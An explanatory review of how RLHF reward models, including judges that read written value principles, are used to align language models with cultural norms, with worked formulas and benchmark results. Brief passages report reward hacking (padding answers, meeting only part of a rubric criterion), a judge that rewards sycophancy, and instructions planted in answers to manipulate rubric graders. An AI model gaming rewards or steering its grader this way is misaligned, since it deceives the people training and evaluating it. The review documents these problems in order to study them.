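# Cultural alignment in RLHF: reward models built from value principles, and the trade-off with general performance

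## What is a reward model, and what does cultural alignment mean?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining makes the model fluent and gives it a lot of information, but does not teach it to answer people consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, completes it with George W. Bush but continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

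Some of that further training has to use human judgement, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to do this. It uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers in place of people. Cultural alignment means trying to make a model's answers fit the norms and expectations of the community that will read them. It depends heavily on whose judgement the reward model represents, because the reward model's scores determine which answers training encourages.

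### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample two or more of its answers to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. They then train the reward model, usually starting from a copy of the same language model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert traces this recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the change as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

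The usual link between a person's choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ the answer the rater rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score the reward model gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

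Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, identify two assumptions behind the method. The first is that a function giving each behaviour a number can express what the user wants, and the second is that a machine-learning model can approximate this function. The first is more problematic for cultural alignment. Suppose that 70% of raters come from a community that prefers one answer to a question about marriage, and 30% from a community that prefers another. If nothing in the prompt tells the communities apart, the best-fitting reward model scores the majority's answer about 0.85 points higher (the natural logarithm of 70/30). A policy trained on that reward moves towards the majority's answer for everybody, because the single score doesn't represent the two communities' preferences separately. Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that the people who judge a finished model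 may differ from those whose choices trained its reward model.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy towards this objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability to each possible answer. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term inside the outer brackets is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers and equals zero when the two models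 behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized relative to the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, also give a version with a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty.

Training restrains the policy because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and Chaudhari and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on limited feedback gives wrong scores to answers unlike those it learned from. This leads to reward hacking, in which training raises the reward by exploiting its errors, without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. For example, if raters slightly favoured longer answers, the policy may learn to pad its answers. A reward for cultural fit could similarly come to favour local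 greetings and place names over substance, and researchers have measured failures of this kind. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can change to exploit such errors, but it does not correct them.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one widely used algorithm for the training step. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm computes

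$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(r_1 - m)^2 + \dots + (r_G - m)^2}{G}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $m$ the group's average reward, and $s$ its standard deviation. Take four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3, the standard deviation about 1.87, and the advantages come to −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the fourth answer more likely and the first two less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network to estimate how good an answer the policy should be expected to give. As Sharma and colleagues explain, GRPO puts the group average in its place. This saves computation, but it also ties learning to whatever variety the group happens to contain. If all the sampled answers take it for granted that a couple alone decides whether to marry, no comparison within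 the group can teach the policy otherwise.

A reward model is useful even if developers don't use it to train the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. This takes N times as much generation per prompt, but it leaves the policy unchanged, so developers can quickly check what the reward model favours. Reward hacking can still occur, because each extra sample is another chance to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

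The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning it outputs one number per answer and gives no reasons. It is usually trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement, often with criteria, and a program extracts the reward from the text. Lambert gives "LLM-as-a-judge" as another name for the approach. Generative reward models are useful for cultural alignment because developers can give them a value principle, a written statement of what an answer should respect, such as "adult children have a duty to care for their parents". Developers can then change the norm by rewriting a sentence, whereas a scalar model would usually need new comparisons. But writing a judgement is slower than outputting a number, and the reward depends partly on how the judging model interprets the principle.

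### Four things called culture

Research on cultural alignment uses the word "culture" for several things, and a model can get some right and others wrong. One is factual knowledge, such as which dish people eat at a festival or what a gesture means. Another is values, meaning what people hold to be important or right, such as whether duty to one's family outweighs one's own wishes. A third is norms of behaviour, which are expectations about particular situations, such as whether a junior employee may contradict a manager in a meeting. The last is language, including forms of address and levels of politeness. From here on, "cultural norm" means a value principle attributed to a particular community, which can express either a value or an expectation about conduct.

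A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might know that parents in many Indian families take part in choosing a spouse, say so in fluent Hindi, and still advise the user to put personal wishes first. That answer would pass an evaluation of knowledge or fluency, but it might not satisfy a user who expected the advice to start from the family.

Most experiments use country or language to represent culture, because large surveys report results by country and every prompt is already in some language. The two labels group people differently. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests models in Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and in English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, so the language of the prompt alone could not distinguish a user in Nairobi from one in London. Country labels are also limited, because national averages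 hide differences of region, religion, class and generation, and provide little information about migrants and their children.

There is fairly direct evidence that language is a poor substitute for culture. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with survey answers from the matching populations. The judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), the effect of switching from English to the local language depended on the model. Claude's answers became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change. Naming the user's country shifted the answers of all three.

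### Three ways of measuring values

This literature uses the World Values Survey (WVS) more than any other source. Since 1981 its researchers have surveyed samples of people about family, religion, work and politics in repeated waves, most recently from 2017 to 2022. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) cites the question of whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and reports that the survey covers more than a hundred countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and individual rights. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

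Social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory starts from individuals and names ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. It arranges them in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the theory's 40-item questionnaire to Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and found that all three ranked benevolence and universalism highly.

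Geert Hofstede derived his cultural dimensions from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. There are now six, including individualism versus collectivism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority. He designed the scores to compare national averages, so they don't describe any particular person. This limit is easy to overlook when a score is turned into an instruction for a chatbot.

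All three instruments record what people say they value. Whoever turns the survey results into training material must still decide how those values should affect the wording of a model's advice, for example to someone with a sick father and a job offer abroad.

### Evidence of a Western lean

The most prominent recent test of models against such data is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human data came from 90,802 people, who rated statements from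 one to five, and that the team collected 103,680 model responses, repeating each question ten times. The team measured overall error as the Euclidean distance between the model's estimates and the human averages across the six concerns.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among individual moral concerns, they tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Their estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To rule out an effect of English, the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations.

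The researchers write in La Nación that they queried the GPT models in 2024 and that it remains unclear whether newer models show the same pattern. The models were also asked to estimate other people's values, which is closer to a test of factual knowledge than of the values a model expresses when giving advice. A model could get better at these estimates and still give the same advice.

A newer study, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for users in ten countries, and scored 840 responses against the WVS. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist on the study's scale than the survey answers from the user's country. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, reflecting an old stereotype of a collectivist society that current answers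 do not support. The individualist lean was larger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in those about authority at work. "Western bias" is therefore too coarse a description of the models' advice, at least in these scenarios.

Il Post reports that *The Economist* gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 models in June 2026. All landed in the self-expression half of the cultural map except Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Two models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, scored further toward self-expression than Sweden. None matched the values of Latin American or African countries. Chinese models also seem to differ less from American ones than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) gave a moral questionnaire to Chinese and American models and found that American values persisted in the Chinese ones.

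*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) raises a serious objection to reading too much into the map. It reproduces the lean but attributes it more to the survey, which typically asks ten questions in English and plots the answers on two axes, than to training data. If training data were the cause, a model adapted to Arabic should move towards Arab countries, but the Arabic-adapted AceGPT-7B did not. This is only one small model, and the dilemma study found a lean without using the map. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any alignment method whose only evidence of success is that a model moved closer to a country on the map.

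Very simple measures can also reduce the lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which naming a nationality in the prompt brought later GPT versions closer to the survey answers for 71–81% of countries. Any training method has to do better than that, since adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's parameters.

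### Where cultural training might cost something

Training a model on cultural values changes its parameters, which may worsen its performance on other tasks. The conflict between cultural appropriateness and helpfulness would be most visible within a single answer. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad while their father is ill. A reply that honours a duty to parents may be less direct, or may leave out an option the user would have wanted to hear about. To detect this, researchers have to score the same answer for both helpfulness and cultural appropriateness.

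Cultural training can also cause a separate problem by making a model worse at unrelated tasks. Respect for elders does not conflict with solving an equation, but the model uses the same parameters for both, so training on one can disturb the other. Tests of mathematics, coding and instruction-following before and after the cultural training can show whether it has affected general performance, meaning helpfulness and accuracy where culture is not at issue. A model might lose nothing on these tests and still give evasive advice about the job, or it might do worse on them without becoming evasive.

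A policy that moves towards one community's norms may also move away from another's, as in the case of the 70% and the 30%, unless the prompt shows who the answer is for. An average over countries can hide this loss completely, and only separate scores for each community would show it.

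## How can a written principle be turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer, but a value principle is only a sentence, so a language model has to judge answers by it. In the oldest method, the language model makes these judgments before the reward model is trained. In later methods, it makes them every time an answer needs a score. This timing affects how easily a principle can be revised later or different principles applied for different communities.

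### Comparisons labelled by an AI judge

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, kept the RLHF pipeline but replaced some of the human raters with a language model. The model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, called a constitution, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers then train a scalar reward model on many of these choices, just as they would on human choices. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflect* that the method used only one principle at a time.

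Only the judge reads the principle, so developers who reword it have to collect new verdicts and retrain the reward model. If the judge applied conflicting principles to similar prompts, the reward model averages them, as it does with raters who split 70% to 30% over marriage. The reward model also reproduces the judge's mistakes. If the judge took "respect for parents" to mean mentioning them politely, the model would reward polite mentions, and the score would not show why.

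### A reward model that reads the principle

Developers can avoid this retraining by making the principle an input to the reward model. SALMON (2023) introduced this idea as "instructable reward models". *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that SALMON's developers released the final policy but not the reward model or its training data, and did not systematically test how well the reward model worked with new principles.

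One simple way to get a number is to ask the reward model whether an answer satisfies the principle, and to compare the probabilities it gives to the words "Yes" and "No". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $c$ the principle. The reward is zero when the model gives both words the same probability, and it grows quickly as the model approaches certainty.

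Take the user with the sick father and the job offer abroad. Answer A advises asking the employer for a later start and staying until the father's care is settled. Answer B advises accepting now and paying for a carer. The duty principle is "the answer puts care for parents before the user's career", and the career principle is the opposite. With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

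| Principle | P(Yes) for A | Reward for A | P(Yes) for B | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before career | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Career before duty | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.85 | 1.73 |

In a GRPO group with only these two answers, A would have an advantage of +1 and B of −1 under the duty principle, and the signs would swap under the career principle. The same reward model would therefore train the policy in opposite directions under the two principles.

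RewardAnything is a generative reward model built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It takes a principle, a prompt and several answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the answers. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Four large models scored answers under each principle, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of the models' scores supported. The researchers then trained RewardAnything with GRPO, rewarding evaluations that matched this consensus.

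On RABench, the trained model ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, against 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before the training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy dropped to 67.4% when the researchers removed the principles from both training and scoring, and to 62.3% when they replaced GRPO with supervised training on the same data, an approach they compare to SALMON's. GPT-4.1's score is inflated because it was one of the four models that supplied the correct orderings. Two people checked every ranking in the benchmark, but they were confirming orderings the models had already agreed on. The principles also concern text quality, so they are a mild test of a method meant to accept any value.

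Yu and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They used 2,000 prompts and one long principle, which prescribed refusing harmful requests, rarely refusing safe ones, and gently offering alternatives when a refusal was necessary. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives more often when it refused. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, also rated its general answers above those of the original model. No one had to collect preference data for this training, which is the approach's main advantage for communities that have little such data.

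### RLBFF: principles taken from people's comments

Yu and colleagues wrote their principles in advance. Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), from Nvidia, extracts principles from people's comments on answers. The comments come from a dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two answers and up to three comments per answer. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions wrote the comments, all in English.

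Wang and colleagues gave each comment to DeepSeek V3, a large open model, and asked it to list the principles the annotator had applied. For every principle the model had to quote the supporting passage and state whether the answer satisfied it: yes, no or partially. A complaint that a program lacks explanatory notes becomes "includes inline comments: no". The researchers then filtered the results:

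- They removed principles whose quoted passage did not match the comment (2.2%), and "helpfulness", which is a verdict on the whole answer.
- They removed principles marked "partially" (13.8%), because annotators differ on what partial fulfilment means.
- They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one, as measured by a model that compares meanings.

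The agreement filter was by far the strictest, reducing 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging duplicates that different annotators had worded differently left 33,000. The most common principles are clarity, accuracy and relevance. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of them.

This filter is sensible for general quality because it removes one person's quirks, but it would be a poor choice for cultural norms. If annotators from three communities comment on the advice about the job abroad and only one objects that it ignores the father, the filter deletes that objection.

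Wang and colleagues used the filtered data to train two reward models that take a principle as input. The scalar version, based on Llama-3.3-70B, produces a score in under a tenth of a second. The generative version, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons first and takes more than ten seconds. They compared the two models on three benchmarks. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model scores the correct answer higher. PrincipleBench, which they built, has 487 pairs of answers in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not.

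| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | PrincipleBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, scalar | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| RLBFF, generative | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, same prompts and answers | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

Yu and colleagues reported 86.4 for RewardAnything on RM-Bench. The lower figure is an average that weights the benchmark's four subject areas equally, as its designers intended. RewardAnything did poorly on JudgeBench partly because its judgments depend on the order of the answers. It was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. RLBFF doesn't have this problem because it scores one answer at a time.

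RLBFF's own scores depend on the researchers' choice of principle. For the first two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues assigned a principle to each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. They assigned "ethical compliance" to JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which is an odd match. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scalar model fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and to 70.9 on JudgeBench, only two points above the Bradley–Terry model.

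On PrincipleBench, a Bradley–Terry model that never sees the principle scores 89.5%, close to the 91.6% scored by the best principle-reading model. Raters already like clarity, relevance and a lack of repetition, so a reward model can do well on this benchmark by ignoring the principle and picking the generally better answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would apply a principle that most raters did not share.

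Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-32B policy with GRPO, using the generative reward model. The policy's score rose from 9.38 to 9.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, from 44.0% to 55.6% on Arena Hard v2, and from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench. All three benchmarks use a strong model to grade answers to open-ended or difficult requests. Training with the Bradley–Terry reward model instead gave 9.45, 47.5% and 67.4. The RLBFF policy roughly matched o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, strong reasoning models of early 2025, at under 5% of their running cost.

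This is good evidence that training on written principles need not harm general performance, as long as the principles describe general quality. It is weaker evidence that the principles caused the gain, because the RLBFF reward came from a model that reasons before judging and the baseline reward came from one that does not. The reasoning may therefore explain some or all of the gain. The policy also never saw the principle for each prompt, so it learned a single way of answering for all users.

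### Separate rules with separate weights

A constitution covers many behaviours at once, and a single score hides which of them an answer got right. Developers can instead have a judge check each rule separately and add up the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the answer's score on rule $k$ and $w_k$ is that rule's weight. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) used such checks for safety. According to Wang and colleagues, an ordinary language model checks whether an answer complies with specific rules from a fixed list of about ten, such as including a brief apology in a refusal. Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) applies lists of criteria with hand-set weights to subjects where no program can verify the answer. If a prompted model does the checking, only the model that writes the answers needs training.

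In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to break Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, and kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments to be useful. Three open models then scored candidate answers on these items and ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers estimated the items' weights from each model's rankings.

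The weights exposed a problem that a single score would have hidden. Anthropic wrote the constitution to discourage sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to think, but Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave it a positive weight. When the other two judges applied the same constitution, the weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could correct the error by changing one number, and models trained on the corrected reward were much less swayed by users' opinions. Performance on tests of knowledge and instruction-following remained broadly stable as the weights changed, though some trained models scored below their starting points.

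Gaebler and colleagues trained their model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool. They did not let the policy search for high-scoring answers during reinforcement learning, which is when reward hacking usually appears. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites earlier findings that policies exploit criteria with several parts by satisfying only some of the parts. Under a rule such as "names the duty to parents and explains how to meet it from abroad", an answer could earn credit just for naming the duty. Instructions planted in an answer can also manipulate the judge directly. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models grade legal answers, cites an average success rate of 56.9% for such attempts to influence a rubric-based grader.

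Adding a rule can also distort the scores for other rules. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one rule changes with the other rules that the judge checks at the same time, even when the answer stays the same. A developer who adds a rule about respect for elders may therefore alter the scores for accuracy, unless the judge checks each rule in a separate call.

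### Criteria the reward model writes for itself

DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed list, then grades the answers by those criteria. A question about a tax form can therefore get different criteria from one about a funeral, and nobody has to foresee every kind of request. Wang and colleagues explain that models of this type learn to predict the rankings in existing preference datasets, with the criteria as an intermediate step.

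The drawback for cultural alignment is that users cannot supply or replace the criteria. Yu and colleagues object that the same two answers can deserve different rankings under different standards, and a model that picks its own standard doesn't allow for this. If the preference data favour advice built on individual choice, the model will probably write "respects the user's autonomy" as a criterion for the job abroad. Developers could read the reason for the reward, but it would be the majority's reason.

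### Principles without a reward model

Other methods apply a principle while the model is answering, without training it. In Reflect, Bell and colleagues put the whole constitution in the prompt and have the model draft an answer. The model then rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it if any rating is below 3. They report that the models followed the principles better, including some unlike those they were originally trained on, and that scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not change significantly.

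Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, intervene at the level of single tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time. They compare each token's probability with and without the principle in the prompt:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If the principle doubles a token's probability, this quantity is about 0.69. The method adds the values for the current and previous tokens and uses the sum as a reward, which strengthens the principle's effect on the wording. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model has already learned what it needs to follow the principle. If it has learned a norm incorrectly, the method would amplify the error.

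### When the principle contradicts what the judge has learned

The example of the job abroad rests on the assumption that reversing the principle reverses the ranking. Cultural principles will often depend on this assumption, because a judge may have to prefer an answer that it was previously trained to mark down.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model prompted to act as judge, would change its verdict when the criterion was reversed. They took 1,000 medical conversations, kept each answer fixed and had another model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

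These numbers should be discounted somewhat. An answer that mentions no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states a wrong dose", so the verdict should stay the same when one criterion replaces the other. The judge was also bad at the task in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdicts differed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A stronger judge might do much better on both tests.

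*APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting a model's style to its user, includes a check that is easier to interpret. The judge scores every answer twice, once for following a principle and once for avoiding it. On the scale used, the two scores should add up to about 11, and across many answers one should fall as the other rises. If the judge gives high marks both times, it is scoring something other than the principle, most likely general quality. Anyone planning to train on cultural norms could easily run this check first.

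Another approach is to compare answers of equal general quality. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the two answers in each pair differ only in whether they meet a particular user's needs. Leading reward models performed poorly on it. Their benchmark scores also predicted how good the answers were when the models were used for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, so the weakness carries over to the policy. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) examines whether reward models can judge answers by a particular user's values and style preferences.

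The numbers on a scale can interfere with how a judge applies the principle. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their definitions. After converting the scores back, the researchers found that agreement with the original scores did not improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and fell in some by more than ordinary noise would explain.

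None of these studies tests a reversed principle on a reward model trained specifically to follow principles, such as RewardAnything or RLBFF. Such training may well help, but the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks where the principle favors the responses most people would prefer anyway.

### Who decides what a principle means?

A judge that follows principles perfectly would still have to work out what they require. For example, the principle "Adult children have a duty to care for their parents" doesn't settle whether sending money from abroad counts as care, whether having a sister who lives nearby changes the duty, or what to do when the duty conflicts with another principle in the same constitution.

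Suppose answer A is better by one point on duty to parents, and answer B is better by one point on the user's own wishes. If duty has weight $w$ and the user's wishes have weight $1-w$, A's lead is $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$. If the constitution gives no weights, the lead can be anything from −1 to 1, and the text supports neither answer. If it gives duty between 60% and 80% of the weight, the lead is between 0.2 and 0.6, and A wins under every allowed weighting. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats a verdict as supported only when the same answer wins under every allowed weighting. It uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without declaring the trade-off the verdict needed.

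They tested six open models on 1,345 conflicts of this kind, giving them the exact scores on each criterion. They told the models to declare such cases undecided and not to count which answer won on more criteria, but the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the answers swapped places favoured the answer that won on more criteria, as the forbidden rule would. Models that reasoned before answering made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning could not make up for a rubric that left the trade-off open, though. When GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, had to read and judge real answers under such a rubric, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

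Language-model judges also tend to fill gaps in grading criteria in the same way. *SoK* describes a study of Thai bar exams in which the grading rules did not cover a point and three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores consistent with or close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language-model judges fall short of human raters where a criterion's meaning depends on a population or on the raters' shared habits, as it does with "respectful" and "modest". The study does not establish whether the judges read the criteria too literally or share a bias from training.

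One option is to write more detailed rubrics, as Gaebler and colleagues did with their 329 items. This leaves less room for interpretation and makes errors like rewarding sycophancy visible. But more detail doesn't reliably increase agreement. *SoK* cites studies in which finer grading scales lowered agreement, as did letting a language model elaborate on human-written rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that verdicts change systematically with a rubric's wording, so each added sentence can also change the verdict.

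Examples can clarify points that a definition leaves open. Pan and colleagues suggest that the people responsible for a rubric supply sample comparisons, which rule out some weightings without anyone naming a percentage. A few decided cases about parents and jobs abroad might convey a community's priorities better than a longer statement of the duty. But examples can narrow a judge's attention too much. When Wang and colleagues included examples in their instructions for extracting principles, the results were so skewed that they went back to instructions without them.

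That leaves checks by people, which both RewardAnything and RLBFF used on a modest scale. These checks need repeating because people's criteria shift as they grade, a pattern that *Rubrics Carry the Standard* attributes to earlier work on evaluation tools. Who does the checking also matters a great deal. Pan and colleagues applied a strict rule to a set of human ratings, under which one answer beats another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when it used that rater's own scores for each criterion, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other raters' scores. Outsiders checking whether an answer honours a community's principle could agree with its members on the principle's wording and still reward the wrong answer.

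## Where do cultural principles come from, and whom do they represent?

A cultural norm is a claim about a community, so it needs a basis. Researchers have used survey results, existing collections of norms, public votes, statements by community members, and answers from language models playing those members. These sources differ in whose views they record and in how much the resulting principles reveal about disagreement within the community.

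### Survey majorities

The World Values Survey already covers many countries, so turning its results into training data takes little work. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* to create models to compare with their own data. They treated each country's most frequent answer to a question as the correct one, which produced 222 to 258 training examples for each of four Asian countries. They acknowledge that this reduces disagreement within a country to a single label.

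Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 550 think adult children should live near their ageing parents and 450 do not. The majority answer becomes the norm "adult children should live near their ageing parents". A split of 95 to 5 would produce the same norm, so the norm doesn't record the size of the majority. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these people's comparisons would reflect it. The majority's answer would score 0.20 points higher than the minority's at 55 to 45, and 2.94 points higher at 95 to 5. If the minority's answer were clearer or more accurate, that could easily make up the first gap, but rarely the second.

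The norm also doesn't show who disagrees. If half the sample is over 45, and 80% of them agree but only 30% of younger people do, overall agreement is still 55%, yet a chatbot that followed the norm would contradict 70% of younger users. The norm would also reverse if just 51 of the 1,000 people switched from agreeing to disagreeing.

Following the majority answer is defensible when a model must recommend one thing, because it disappoints the fewest people. In the example, it would match 55% of people, whereas giving the two answers at random in the surveyed proportions would match about 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²). But it is wrong to present the majority answer as what the community believes. "People here are divided on this, and older people agree more often" would be a more accurate principle, though much harder for a judge to turn into a score.

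### Norms from existing collections

Other researchers start from norms that are already written down. Yao and colleagues drew on CultureBank, which has 22,990 cultural descriptions from social media, and CIVICS, which has 699 value-laden statements from public sources. Such texts are closer to usable principles than survey percentages are, and they can cover situations that no survey includes. But the social media descriptions don't come from a defined sample of the community. People may post about a custom because they find it odd, and readers can't tell from the post how many members of the community accept it.

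It can also be hard to tell from a collection of cultural data where it came from. CultureLLM expanded World Values Survey answers by rewording them, while CulturePark had language-model agents with assigned cultures talk to each other. A developer who downloads "cultural" training data may therefore get the majority's survey answers from the first and a model's guesses about a culture from the second.

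### A constitution by public vote

Public deliberation lets people propose the principles themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used it to train what they believe was the first language model based on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and the team had 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals.

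Software then sorted the participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted. It found two, containing roughly two-thirds and one-third of them. The team ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

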